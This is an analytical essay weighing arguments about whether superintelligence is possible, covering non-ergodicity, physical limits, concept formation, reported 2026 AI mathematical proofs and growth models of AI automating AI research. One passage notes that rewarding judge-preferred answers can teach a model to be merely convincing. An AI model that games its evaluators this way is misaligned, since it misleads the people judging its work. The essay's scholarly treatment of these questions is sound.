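The mathematical part of the argument concerns "non-ergodic" processes, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens in one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if a coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail leave a gambler with only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth. If everyone starts with £100, the average after a hundred rounds is about £13,000, because a very few gamblers win enormous sums. A gambler who gets fifty heads and fifty tails has 52p.

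Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that a system will meet the same sort of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings never satisfy this assumption, so good results on old data don't guarantee good results in new situations. This is a real difficulty, and it explains some failures of AI systems. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail. For example, Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a line of arithmetic describes it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems have no such regularity, but they needed to prove that claim and have only asserted it.

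Learning doesn't in principle depend on ergodicity, either. The theoretical agent AIXI, for example, allows for environments whose rules keep changing. No computer can run AIXI, but it shows that a learner need not assume the future will repeat the past.

Human intelligence is harder for Landgrebe and Smith to explain. They say that a human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. They are also materialists, so they think the brain is purely physical. On their view, then, a physical object can cope with an unpredictable world without an accurate model of it, and it is unclear why a computer would need one.

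The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, makes this his main objection. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), he argues that the book sets an unreasonable standard. For example, it requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as mathematical proof, when it would be enough for them to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Human abilities also vary widely, so an artificial mind has to fall somewhere within the human range and need not copy any particular brain.

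Rapaport also distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but mostly support the first. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no similar proof. They appeal instead to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever come. Rapaport adds that the book's examples of systems beyond full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, which people routinely build.

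A common argument for the possibility of AI is that brains obey physical laws and a powerful enough computer could simulate anything that does. Landgrebe and Smith reply in their 2026 paper that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. This is a fair objection to copying a brain atom by atom. They are also right that a neural network's ability to represent almost any function doesn't mean that training will find the right one. But they accept that their view, which is about models people can obtain in practice, is compatible with simulation in principle. On that reading, their claim of mathematical impossibility is closer to a claim that the task is too difficult for us.

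Predictions about what is too difficult can be tested. According to Rapaport, the book stated that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. ChatGPT, released the same year as the book, was far from perfect but much better than that claim would suggest.

Landgrebe and Smith now argue that high benchmark scores are misleading because the answers leak into training data. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. Of these, 59.4 per cent had serious flaws, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions raise a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis. They predict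 that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't handle anything missing from their training data. AI proofs of open problems already count against this prediction, because there was no existing proof to leak into the training data.

### How much room physics leaves

Some limits certainly do apply to every machine. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds.

| Kind of limit | Example |
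|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies take time, unless a simulation can replace them |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computing in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop |

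These limits all apply to people too, so they give no reason to think that machines must stop at our level. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether any particular achievement is possible.

One of the physical limits is easy to compare with the brain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

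of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. In a warm room, at 300 kelvins, this comes to 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A brain uses around 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second. At Landauer's limit, that would pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Nobody knows how many erasures it would take to do a brain's work, but we can estimate it roughly. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each handles ten signals a second, that makes 10^15 signals a second, and 20 watts allows about seven million erasures for each one. Even if it took a thousand erasures to reproduce what a synapse does with a signal, an ideal machine could do the work of seven thousand brains on the power of one. Real circuits need much more than the minimum energy to work quickly and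 reliably, so they will fall short of this. But a machine isn't limited to 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because almost every process reaches a point where it can't be improved further. A programmer can make a web browser faster, but it will never fetch a page before the user asks for it. This is true, but a limit doesn't matter much if it is a long way off. In Kaplan's example, the browser goes from taking ten seconds to taking a tenth of a second before it reaches its limit.

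Engineers could still run out of affordable improvements long before they reach Landauer's limit. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that let large models run with less memory, made this case in a December 2025 blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argued that computing depends on moving data as well as on arithmetic, and that moving data takes more time and resources as the distance grows. In his view, graphics chips stopped improving much in performance for their price around 2018, and later gains came mostly from one-time improvements, such as storing numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 makes the arithmetic faster each time, but after that only two halvings remain. Since steady progress in AI also seems to need exponentially growing resources, Dettmers thought that scaling had perhaps one or two years left.

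Dan Fu, who works on running AI models efficiently, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that developers were far from fully using the hardware they already had. He estimated that some prominent training runs used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical capacity. He also pointed out that new models reflect the chips and clusters of a year or two earlier, so the effect of newer hardware had yet to appear.

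The longer trends support Fu, though not conclusively. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task to a quarter each year, even if spending stays flat. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If Dettmers is right and hardware stops improving completely, but algorithms still become three times as efficient each year, the same job would cost about $17,000 after ten years. However, researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so a stall in hardware might slow the algorithms down too. That would be a good reason to expect slower progress, but not enough to support the much stronger conclusion that advanced AI "will not happen".

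### Whether machines can form new concepts

A system with plenty of computing power might still be stuck if it could only rearrange ideas people had given it. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions they are supposed to generate. A language model, for example, learns from text in which people have already divided the world into forces, species and interest rates. It could become extremely good at using these concepts without being able to produce a new one. Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, call a related problem the "abstraction barrier".

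Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible cause, taken from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People think much faster than they can talk, so they have to compress what they know into a small number of powerful ideas. Computers can exchange huge amounts of raw data and may never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give models a working grasp of human abstractions, but the researchers are unsure whether that is enough.

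The barrier could mean two different things. If it means that a computer can't express some concepts, it conflicts with the generality of Turing machines. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) explains that no new concept could extend what a system with that generality can express. A good concept helps such a system by making a long description short. A chess program could describe a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, by listing millions of positions, but it will plan better with a compact way to represent them.

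The other possibility is that computers could represent new concepts but current training methods won't find them. Experiments can test this, and chess provides some evidence. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes work by Schut and colleagues, who searched inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have. They then taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, who were able to learn them, so the concepts were probably real ideas about chess and not just quirks of the program. A defender of the barrier can reply that people had supplied the board, the pieces and the rules, so AlphaZero never had to work out what sort of things its world contained, as a system doing physics would.

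Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that meets this objection, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The date is a good choice because Einstein predicted that year that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct amount. His finished theory roughly doubled the figure because it treats gravity as the curvature of space and time together. A system that reached the larger figure by the same reasoning could not have copied it from its training data. The system should also explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859.

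Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, provided that the researchers kept later knowledge out. That is hard to do, because modern editions of old books have modern introductions, and people who know the answer might reveal it in how they phrase the question. Some critics would still say that the system had only combined existing ideas, since the geometry of curved spaces dates from the 1850s. But Einstein used that geometry too, so their standard would also exclude his work, which makes it a poor test of machines.

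Failure would tell us less, because the system might just be too weak. Much less text survives from before 1911 than a modern language model normally trains on, and almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. Running the test on a series of increasingly difficult discoveries would be more informative, because it would show whether better systems get further.

### Whether anyone knows how

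Newport claims less than the other critics, since he leaves open whether superintelligence is possible. If it is possible, he thinks that it is "many, many key technical innovations away" and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough to reach it.

Newport is right that nobody has a design for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who are much more optimistic, say that their theoretical case that today's methods could lead to superintelligence is neither complete nor conclusive. They argue that training a large model to predict text approximates the predictive half of AIXI, and that developers can add planning to it. They also name three things that current models do poorly: learning continually from experience, working with very long contexts, and planning robustly. These are good candidates for the innovations that Newport says are missing.

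It is less clear how far away this puts superintelligence. Engineers did not know how to build a program that could hold a conversation on almost any subject until shortly before they built one, and they still can't fully explain how it works. Not knowing how to build something is therefore weak evidence about when it will be built. The number of missing innovations adds little unless we also know how quickly researchers produce them, and Newport estimates neither the number nor the rate.

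Besides making models larger, the companies train them by reward and let them use tools and work in teams. Newport stresses that language models are only one kind of AI, and that the systems that mastered games, predicted protein shapes and drive cars were built largely without them. This supports his view that language models are overrated, but it also means that researchers have other methods to use if language models stop improving. He dismisses the companies' hope that AI will make the missing discoveries itself as a "rhetorical crutch". That is fair when the hope replaces any technical detail, but people can measure whether AI can speed up AI research.

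### Any machine, today's methods or a given speed

The arguments differ in how much they would rule out if they were sound.

| Target | Argument | Doubtful premise |
|---|---|---|
| Any machine of a broad kind | Lucas and Penrose, against digital computers | People can know that their own reasoning is consistent |
| | Van Rooij and colleagues, against learning to imitate people | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases |
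| | Landgrebe and Smith, against anything that runs a mathematical model | Intelligent action requires an accurate model of a complex system |
| Today's methods | Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't go beyond them |
| | Newport | The missing innovations are numerous and hard to find |
| A given speed | Dettmers | Better algorithms won't make up for slower gains in hardware |

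An argument that no machine could be superintelligent has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet, so it needs something close to a proof. The three in the table lack such a proof for the conclusion they need. Arguments against today's methods need only evidence about those methods, which makes them more plausible but also easier to overturn. Guerzhoy sorted many sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they involve and found that a surprising number are about learnability, even when they sound more absolute. On this view, a computer could do the task, but a language model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Someone who holds this view should be willing to name a task that language models won't learn, and to change their mind if one learns it.

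## The case that it can be built

Refuting every known argument that superintelligence is impossible would not show that it is possible. A positive case has to start somewhere, and most people start from the human brain, because it is a physical object that thinks. Chalmers set out a careful version in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs roughly like this:

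1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within years or decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within years or decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line, so each holds only if nothing such as a war or a deliberate ban gets in the way. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. But someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, gives all three together only about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The third premise depends mostly on whether AI can speed up the research that improves it, but the first two can be judged without settling that question.

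### Brains and evolution

One argument for the first premise relies on brain emulation. Suppose engineers scanned a brain and wrote a program that copied what each working part did. If the brain is a machine, the program would answer questions much as the brain's owner would, so it would count as AI. It wouldn't matter whether the program was conscious, because the argument depends only on its behaviour.

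Penrose would deny that an ordinary computer could run such a program. A more practical worry is that nobody knows how much detail the program would need. The connections between neurons and the timing of their signals might be enough, or the program might have to track individual molecules, which would be infeasible for a long time. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't fully record how strongly each neuron affects the next. Emulation therefore looks far off rather than impossible, and Chalmers did allow centuries.

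Emulation by itself also gets no further than the human level. In a 2009 talk covered by The New Atlantis, Chalmers said that going beyond that level takes an "extendible" method, roughly one that people can keep improving to get more intelligent systems. Neither having children nor copying brains qualifies. Training neural networks seems to, since developers have been getting better models for years by adding data and computing power. The second premise is therefore most plausible if people reach AI by an extendible method.

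The other argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or intent. Engineers can plan, test one part at a time and discard bad designs quickly, so they should be able to produce it too. Critics reply that evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, which no laboratory will ever have. That is true, but evolution used most of those resources to develop traits such as immune systems and feathers, which engineers don't need to reproduce.

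A harder objection is that evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in a billion billion, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so our own existence is poor evidence that it was easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012. A partial answer is that octopuses and crows, whose ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, independently became good at solving problems. This suggests that the early steps towards intelligence weren't flukes, though it is little evidence about later ones, such as language. Even if human-level intelligence did arise by luck, its existence shows that no law of physics forbids it.

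### Why the human level is an unlikely ceiling

Some limits on human intelligence come from human biology and don't apply to intelligence in general. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and for most of history human brains had to run on whatever food people could find. Data centres have neither constraint. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computers improve.

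Speed and memory are AI's most obvious advantages over people. A current language model can take in several books within seconds, and its developer can speed it up by running it on faster chips. A person can keep only a handful of unfamiliar items in mind at once, while a model can work with hundreds of pages.

Exact copying may matter more. Training a brain surgeon takes well over a decade after leaving school, and training the next one takes just as long. Once a developer had trained an AI to the same standard, each copy would include everything the original had learned, so it would cost only the computer it ran on. The developer could also restore a copy from a backup after a mistake.

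Copies can also share what they learn afterwards. Suppose a thousand copies of a network practise on different cases, and each computes how its weights should change. The developer can average the changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one improves from cases it never saw. But Genewein and colleagues mention that records of someone else's decisions can mislead a learner. If a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look very ill, a system that learns from the files without seeing the patients may conclude that the drug kills people.

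One fairly good reason to expect a ceiling near the human level is that language models learn from human writing. A student who only imitated a teacher might never surpass the teacher. High-quality text is also running short. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust it later this decade, and there is some evidence that models get worse if developers repeatedly train them on their own raw output.

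AlphaZero got around this problem in chess. It searched ahead from each position and trained its network to predict what the search would find, which made the next search better. Developers can do something similar with a language model by letting it work on problems for a long time, keeping the correct solutions and training its successor on them. But they need to be able to tell which solutions are correct.

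### Millions of human-level systems

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Even if no single system became a genius, they suggest, developers could run millions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person, if computing kept getting cheaper. A million of them at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human work in a year, a hundred times the total in DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence.

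An organisation of AIs might also be easier to run than a human one. The head of a large company hears from a few deputies, who hear from their own deputies, and most of what the staff know gets lost on the way up. An AI in charge could talk to every worker directly. Or the AIs could trade with one another, so that prices rather than managers determined what work got done.

Adding people to a group increases how much work it can do, but not necessarily how difficult a problem it can solve. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by the median person, and a crowd of median people can't necessarily do what one expert can. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player, beat more than 50,000 people in a four-month game over the internet. They voted on each move, with advice from strong young players. To outdo a research institute, a million human-level systems would probably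 have to become experts, and the argument assumes that they could.

Identical copies may also add little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n equally good advisers estimate some quantity, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho). Averaging their estimates is then as useful as averaging the estimates of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent advisers. With ten thousand advisers and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about ten, and adding another million would still leave it at about ten. Different instructions might make the copies' errors less alike, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much a group of copies of one model can gain this way.

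Copies are far more useful for searching. If each independent attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, ten thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success. But someone has to recognise it among the failures, which is easy when a computer can check the proofs but very hard when the task is to write a good constitution.

Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and ten thousand form about 50 million. Some work also has to happen in a particular order. If 5 per cent of a job can't be divided up, no number of workers can finish it more than twenty times as fast as one worker. Running each copy faster helps with that 5 per cent, unless it consists of waiting for a physical process, such as the growth of laboratory mice. One persuasive member can also convince the rest of the group of something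 false.

### The record by December 2026

In September 2026 a large group of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof, which constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and gets longer, thinner and faster without limit. The terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force on the fluid stays smooth.

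OpenAI's staff chose the problem. On 1 September they heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, so they set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. They asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Then, in about fifty hours, nearly a hundred agents settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff now judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler result. The staff later used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

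The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If all the agents had worked the whole time, they would have done about a century of continuous work in under four days. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort cost millions of dollars. The rumour concerned unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work, but the credit is in dispute.

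Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this proof the most important, by a significant margin, that an AI model had produced. Scientific American had noted that many experts imagined the problem without an outside force, and that the method might not work without one. The proof kept its position for about ten weeks, until Buckmaster and Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof on 20 November that needs no outside force.

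On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude could not prove it but had raised a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes having two ideas and finding the right setting for combining them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved the right statement and several other programs had checked the proof itself.

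Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a much larger square can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper, and that staff helped with the presentation. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

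Benchmark scores rose quickly as well. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

| Test | Earlier best | November 2026 | Conditions in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 79% | Standard setup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No comparable score in March | GPT-6.2 Astra 100% | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
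| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 74.2% | With tools |

ARC Prize verified GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score. The 79 per cent comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the 8 per cent from the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, and the 74.2 per cent from Anthropic's announcement of the model. Tools may account for some of the gain on that exam.

### Answers that a computer can check

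Few people expected this so soon. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. Mowshowitz points out that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement.

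These were forecasts, and getting a date wrong is less serious than wrongly claiming that machines have a permanent limit. But the proofs also count against claims of permanent limits. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is less clear whether Claude formed new concepts, which the abstraction barrier is supposed to prevent. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

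Famous successes also reveal little about how often AI fails. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Solving or making progress on about 9 per cent of them would be extraordinary for a person, but the model made no reported progress on the rest.

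A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and it can mark ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam against fixed rules or answers. This makes it possible to reward a model millions of times during training and to find the one good attempt among thousands. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. Kai Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This conflicts less with Yudkowsky's prediction than it seems to, because a wedding plan isn't something you can definitely test.

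The evidence is more modest in fields where results can't be checked automatically. In forecasting, where predictions can be checked only after the event, AI has matched professionals but not clearly surpassed them. The quiz experiment on persuasion didn't compare AI with professionals. In biomedicine, Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which agents propose and rank new uses for existing drugs. Some of its suggestions worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory, which is encouraging but far from showing that they would cure a patient.

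Explaining a proof so that people understand it is a part of mathematics that computers can't check. Claude did this badly for the Riemann hypothesis, and The Register described the written proof as 250,000 pages of slop. The VP ≠ VNP paper was far shorter, but people had helped to improve it.

Current AI is also weak at judging its own situation. Shortly before the Riemann announcement, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within about forty days. It answered 0.05 per cent and said anything above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated. It hadn't considered that someone might ask because a proof already existed.

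On this evidence, AI performs at about the level of capable people in fields where answers can't be checked, with some embarrassing lapses. That is good support for Chalmers's first premise. His second premise has strong support only in mathematics and similar fields, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superhuman performance in virtually all domains.

Better training may not close this gap by itself. Genewein and colleagues argue that developers have no scalable way to score general intelligence once it exceeds their own, which they call the "Evaluation Problem". If human judges can't tell an excellent economic policy from a merely convincing one, rewarding the answers they prefer will teach a model to be convincing. AI could help the judges, or split a task into parts that a computer can check, but nobody has shown that this works for every kind of task. Feedback is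 also much slower for some tasks than for others. A government may wait thirty years to find out whether a pension reform worked, while a model can get feedback on a thousand proofs in an afternoon.

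## Whether AI improving AI would carry it far past humans

Researchers can often test a change to a training method on a small model and see within days whether it helps. If AI systems can do this work, better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop, and so, largely, does Chalmers's third premise, that AI a little beyond the human level would soon lead to AI far beyond it. But whether progress speeds up or slows down depends heavily on how much harder each improvement makes the next one.

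### A model of the loop

Economists who study technological progress have a simple way to describe this. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research that goes into improving it. The model is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. If it is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice as much research to improve by a given percentage (when λ is also 1).

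As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that does twice as much work per chip then amounts to twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S = c × S^λ × S^(−β) = c × S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, this factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, if β = 0.8, and 2^0.25, or about 1.19, if β = 1.25. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

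| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 29 months |
| All ten | 2.9 years | 5 years | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. It improves that much even in the slow case, so diminishing returns alone don't keep AI near the human level. They mainly determine how long people have to adjust.

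In the fast case, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. Nobody seems to believe this literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the infinity as a sign that the model must fail at some earlier point, and points to the generation time, which is how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. A large training run can last three months or more, and in the fast case the doubling time falls to three months after five doublings. From then on, progress can keep accelerating only if each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last or takes less time to build. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. But a fixed generation time is only mildly reassuring, because growth could still be faster than exponential.

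Ord also points out that the model describes efficiency, not intelligence. When S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is no cleverer than before. Ord regards this as a lower bound, because the AI could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more. This seems right about the amount of research. But a vast number of capable researchers could produce a system far more intelligent than people only if there are discoveries to be made that would lead to one.

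Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes all three ratios in the table. They thought full automation would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but gave only about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

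Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and academics who have long warned about AI. Chan and colleagues describe the data as limited and the models as simplified. The estimates also come from years when human researchers had rapidly growing amounts of computing power, so they may not hold when AI does the research with a fixed amount.

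### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion in 2024, partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping it going took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, even a fast-growing population of AI researchers might only keep progress steady.

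The growth model suggests a different conclusion. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, so they grew roughly three-million-fold over 43 years. For the growth rate to stay constant while research rose 18-fold, (3,000,000)^β must equal 18^λ, so λ/β is ln 3,000,000 / ln 18, or about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. If chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply.

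A chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good at research. Thorstad similarly argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. This is a better objection than the 18-fold figure. The model avoids it by measuring S in research work instead of transistors, but that leaves open how quickly S is growing. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption. They expect growth to level off eventually in an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what level.

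François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI tests, objected in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would not do what human brains do, and most of what people achieve comes from the culture and tools around them. He concluded that an AI's surroundings would keep it from becoming vastly more intelligent just by improving its own "brain". He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists keeps growing.

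This is a good argument against a lone program thinking its way to superintelligence. It is weaker against an AI company, which also supplies the surroundings, such as code, data, computers, colleagues and money. The comparison with science is also imperfect, because better AI software can turn directly into more AI researchers, while scientific discoveries do not turn directly into more scientists.

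Jerry Kaplan makes a similar appeal to precedent in Persuasion. He points out that programs have been writing programs since the early days of computing, when languages such as Fortran began to translate programmers' instructions into machine code, and nobody worried that Fortran would lead to runaway improvement. Chan and colleagues reply that the effect depends on how much of the work the machine does. Automating half of a job can at most double its speed, whereas automating 99 per cent can make it up to a hundred times faster.

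### Experiments need computers

AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, which use scarce computing power. If a million new researchers had to share the existing computers, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments, which describes how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, a company can make up for missing experiments with more thought. At zero, the two have to rise together, as with drivers and taxis. Their first specification gave 2.58. Their second, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, gave about zero. The same data therefore suggest either that computing power is hardly a bottleneck or that a shortage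 of it would prevent an explosion driven by software alone.

Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research could improve these extrapolations. An AI that got better at designing informative experiments that use little compute would ease the compute bottleneck without more chips.

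Even a middle assumption makes a large difference. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power can't grow, λ is effectively 0.55. In the fast case above, where β is 0.8, the exponent λ − β becomes −0.25, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, the same as in the slow case.

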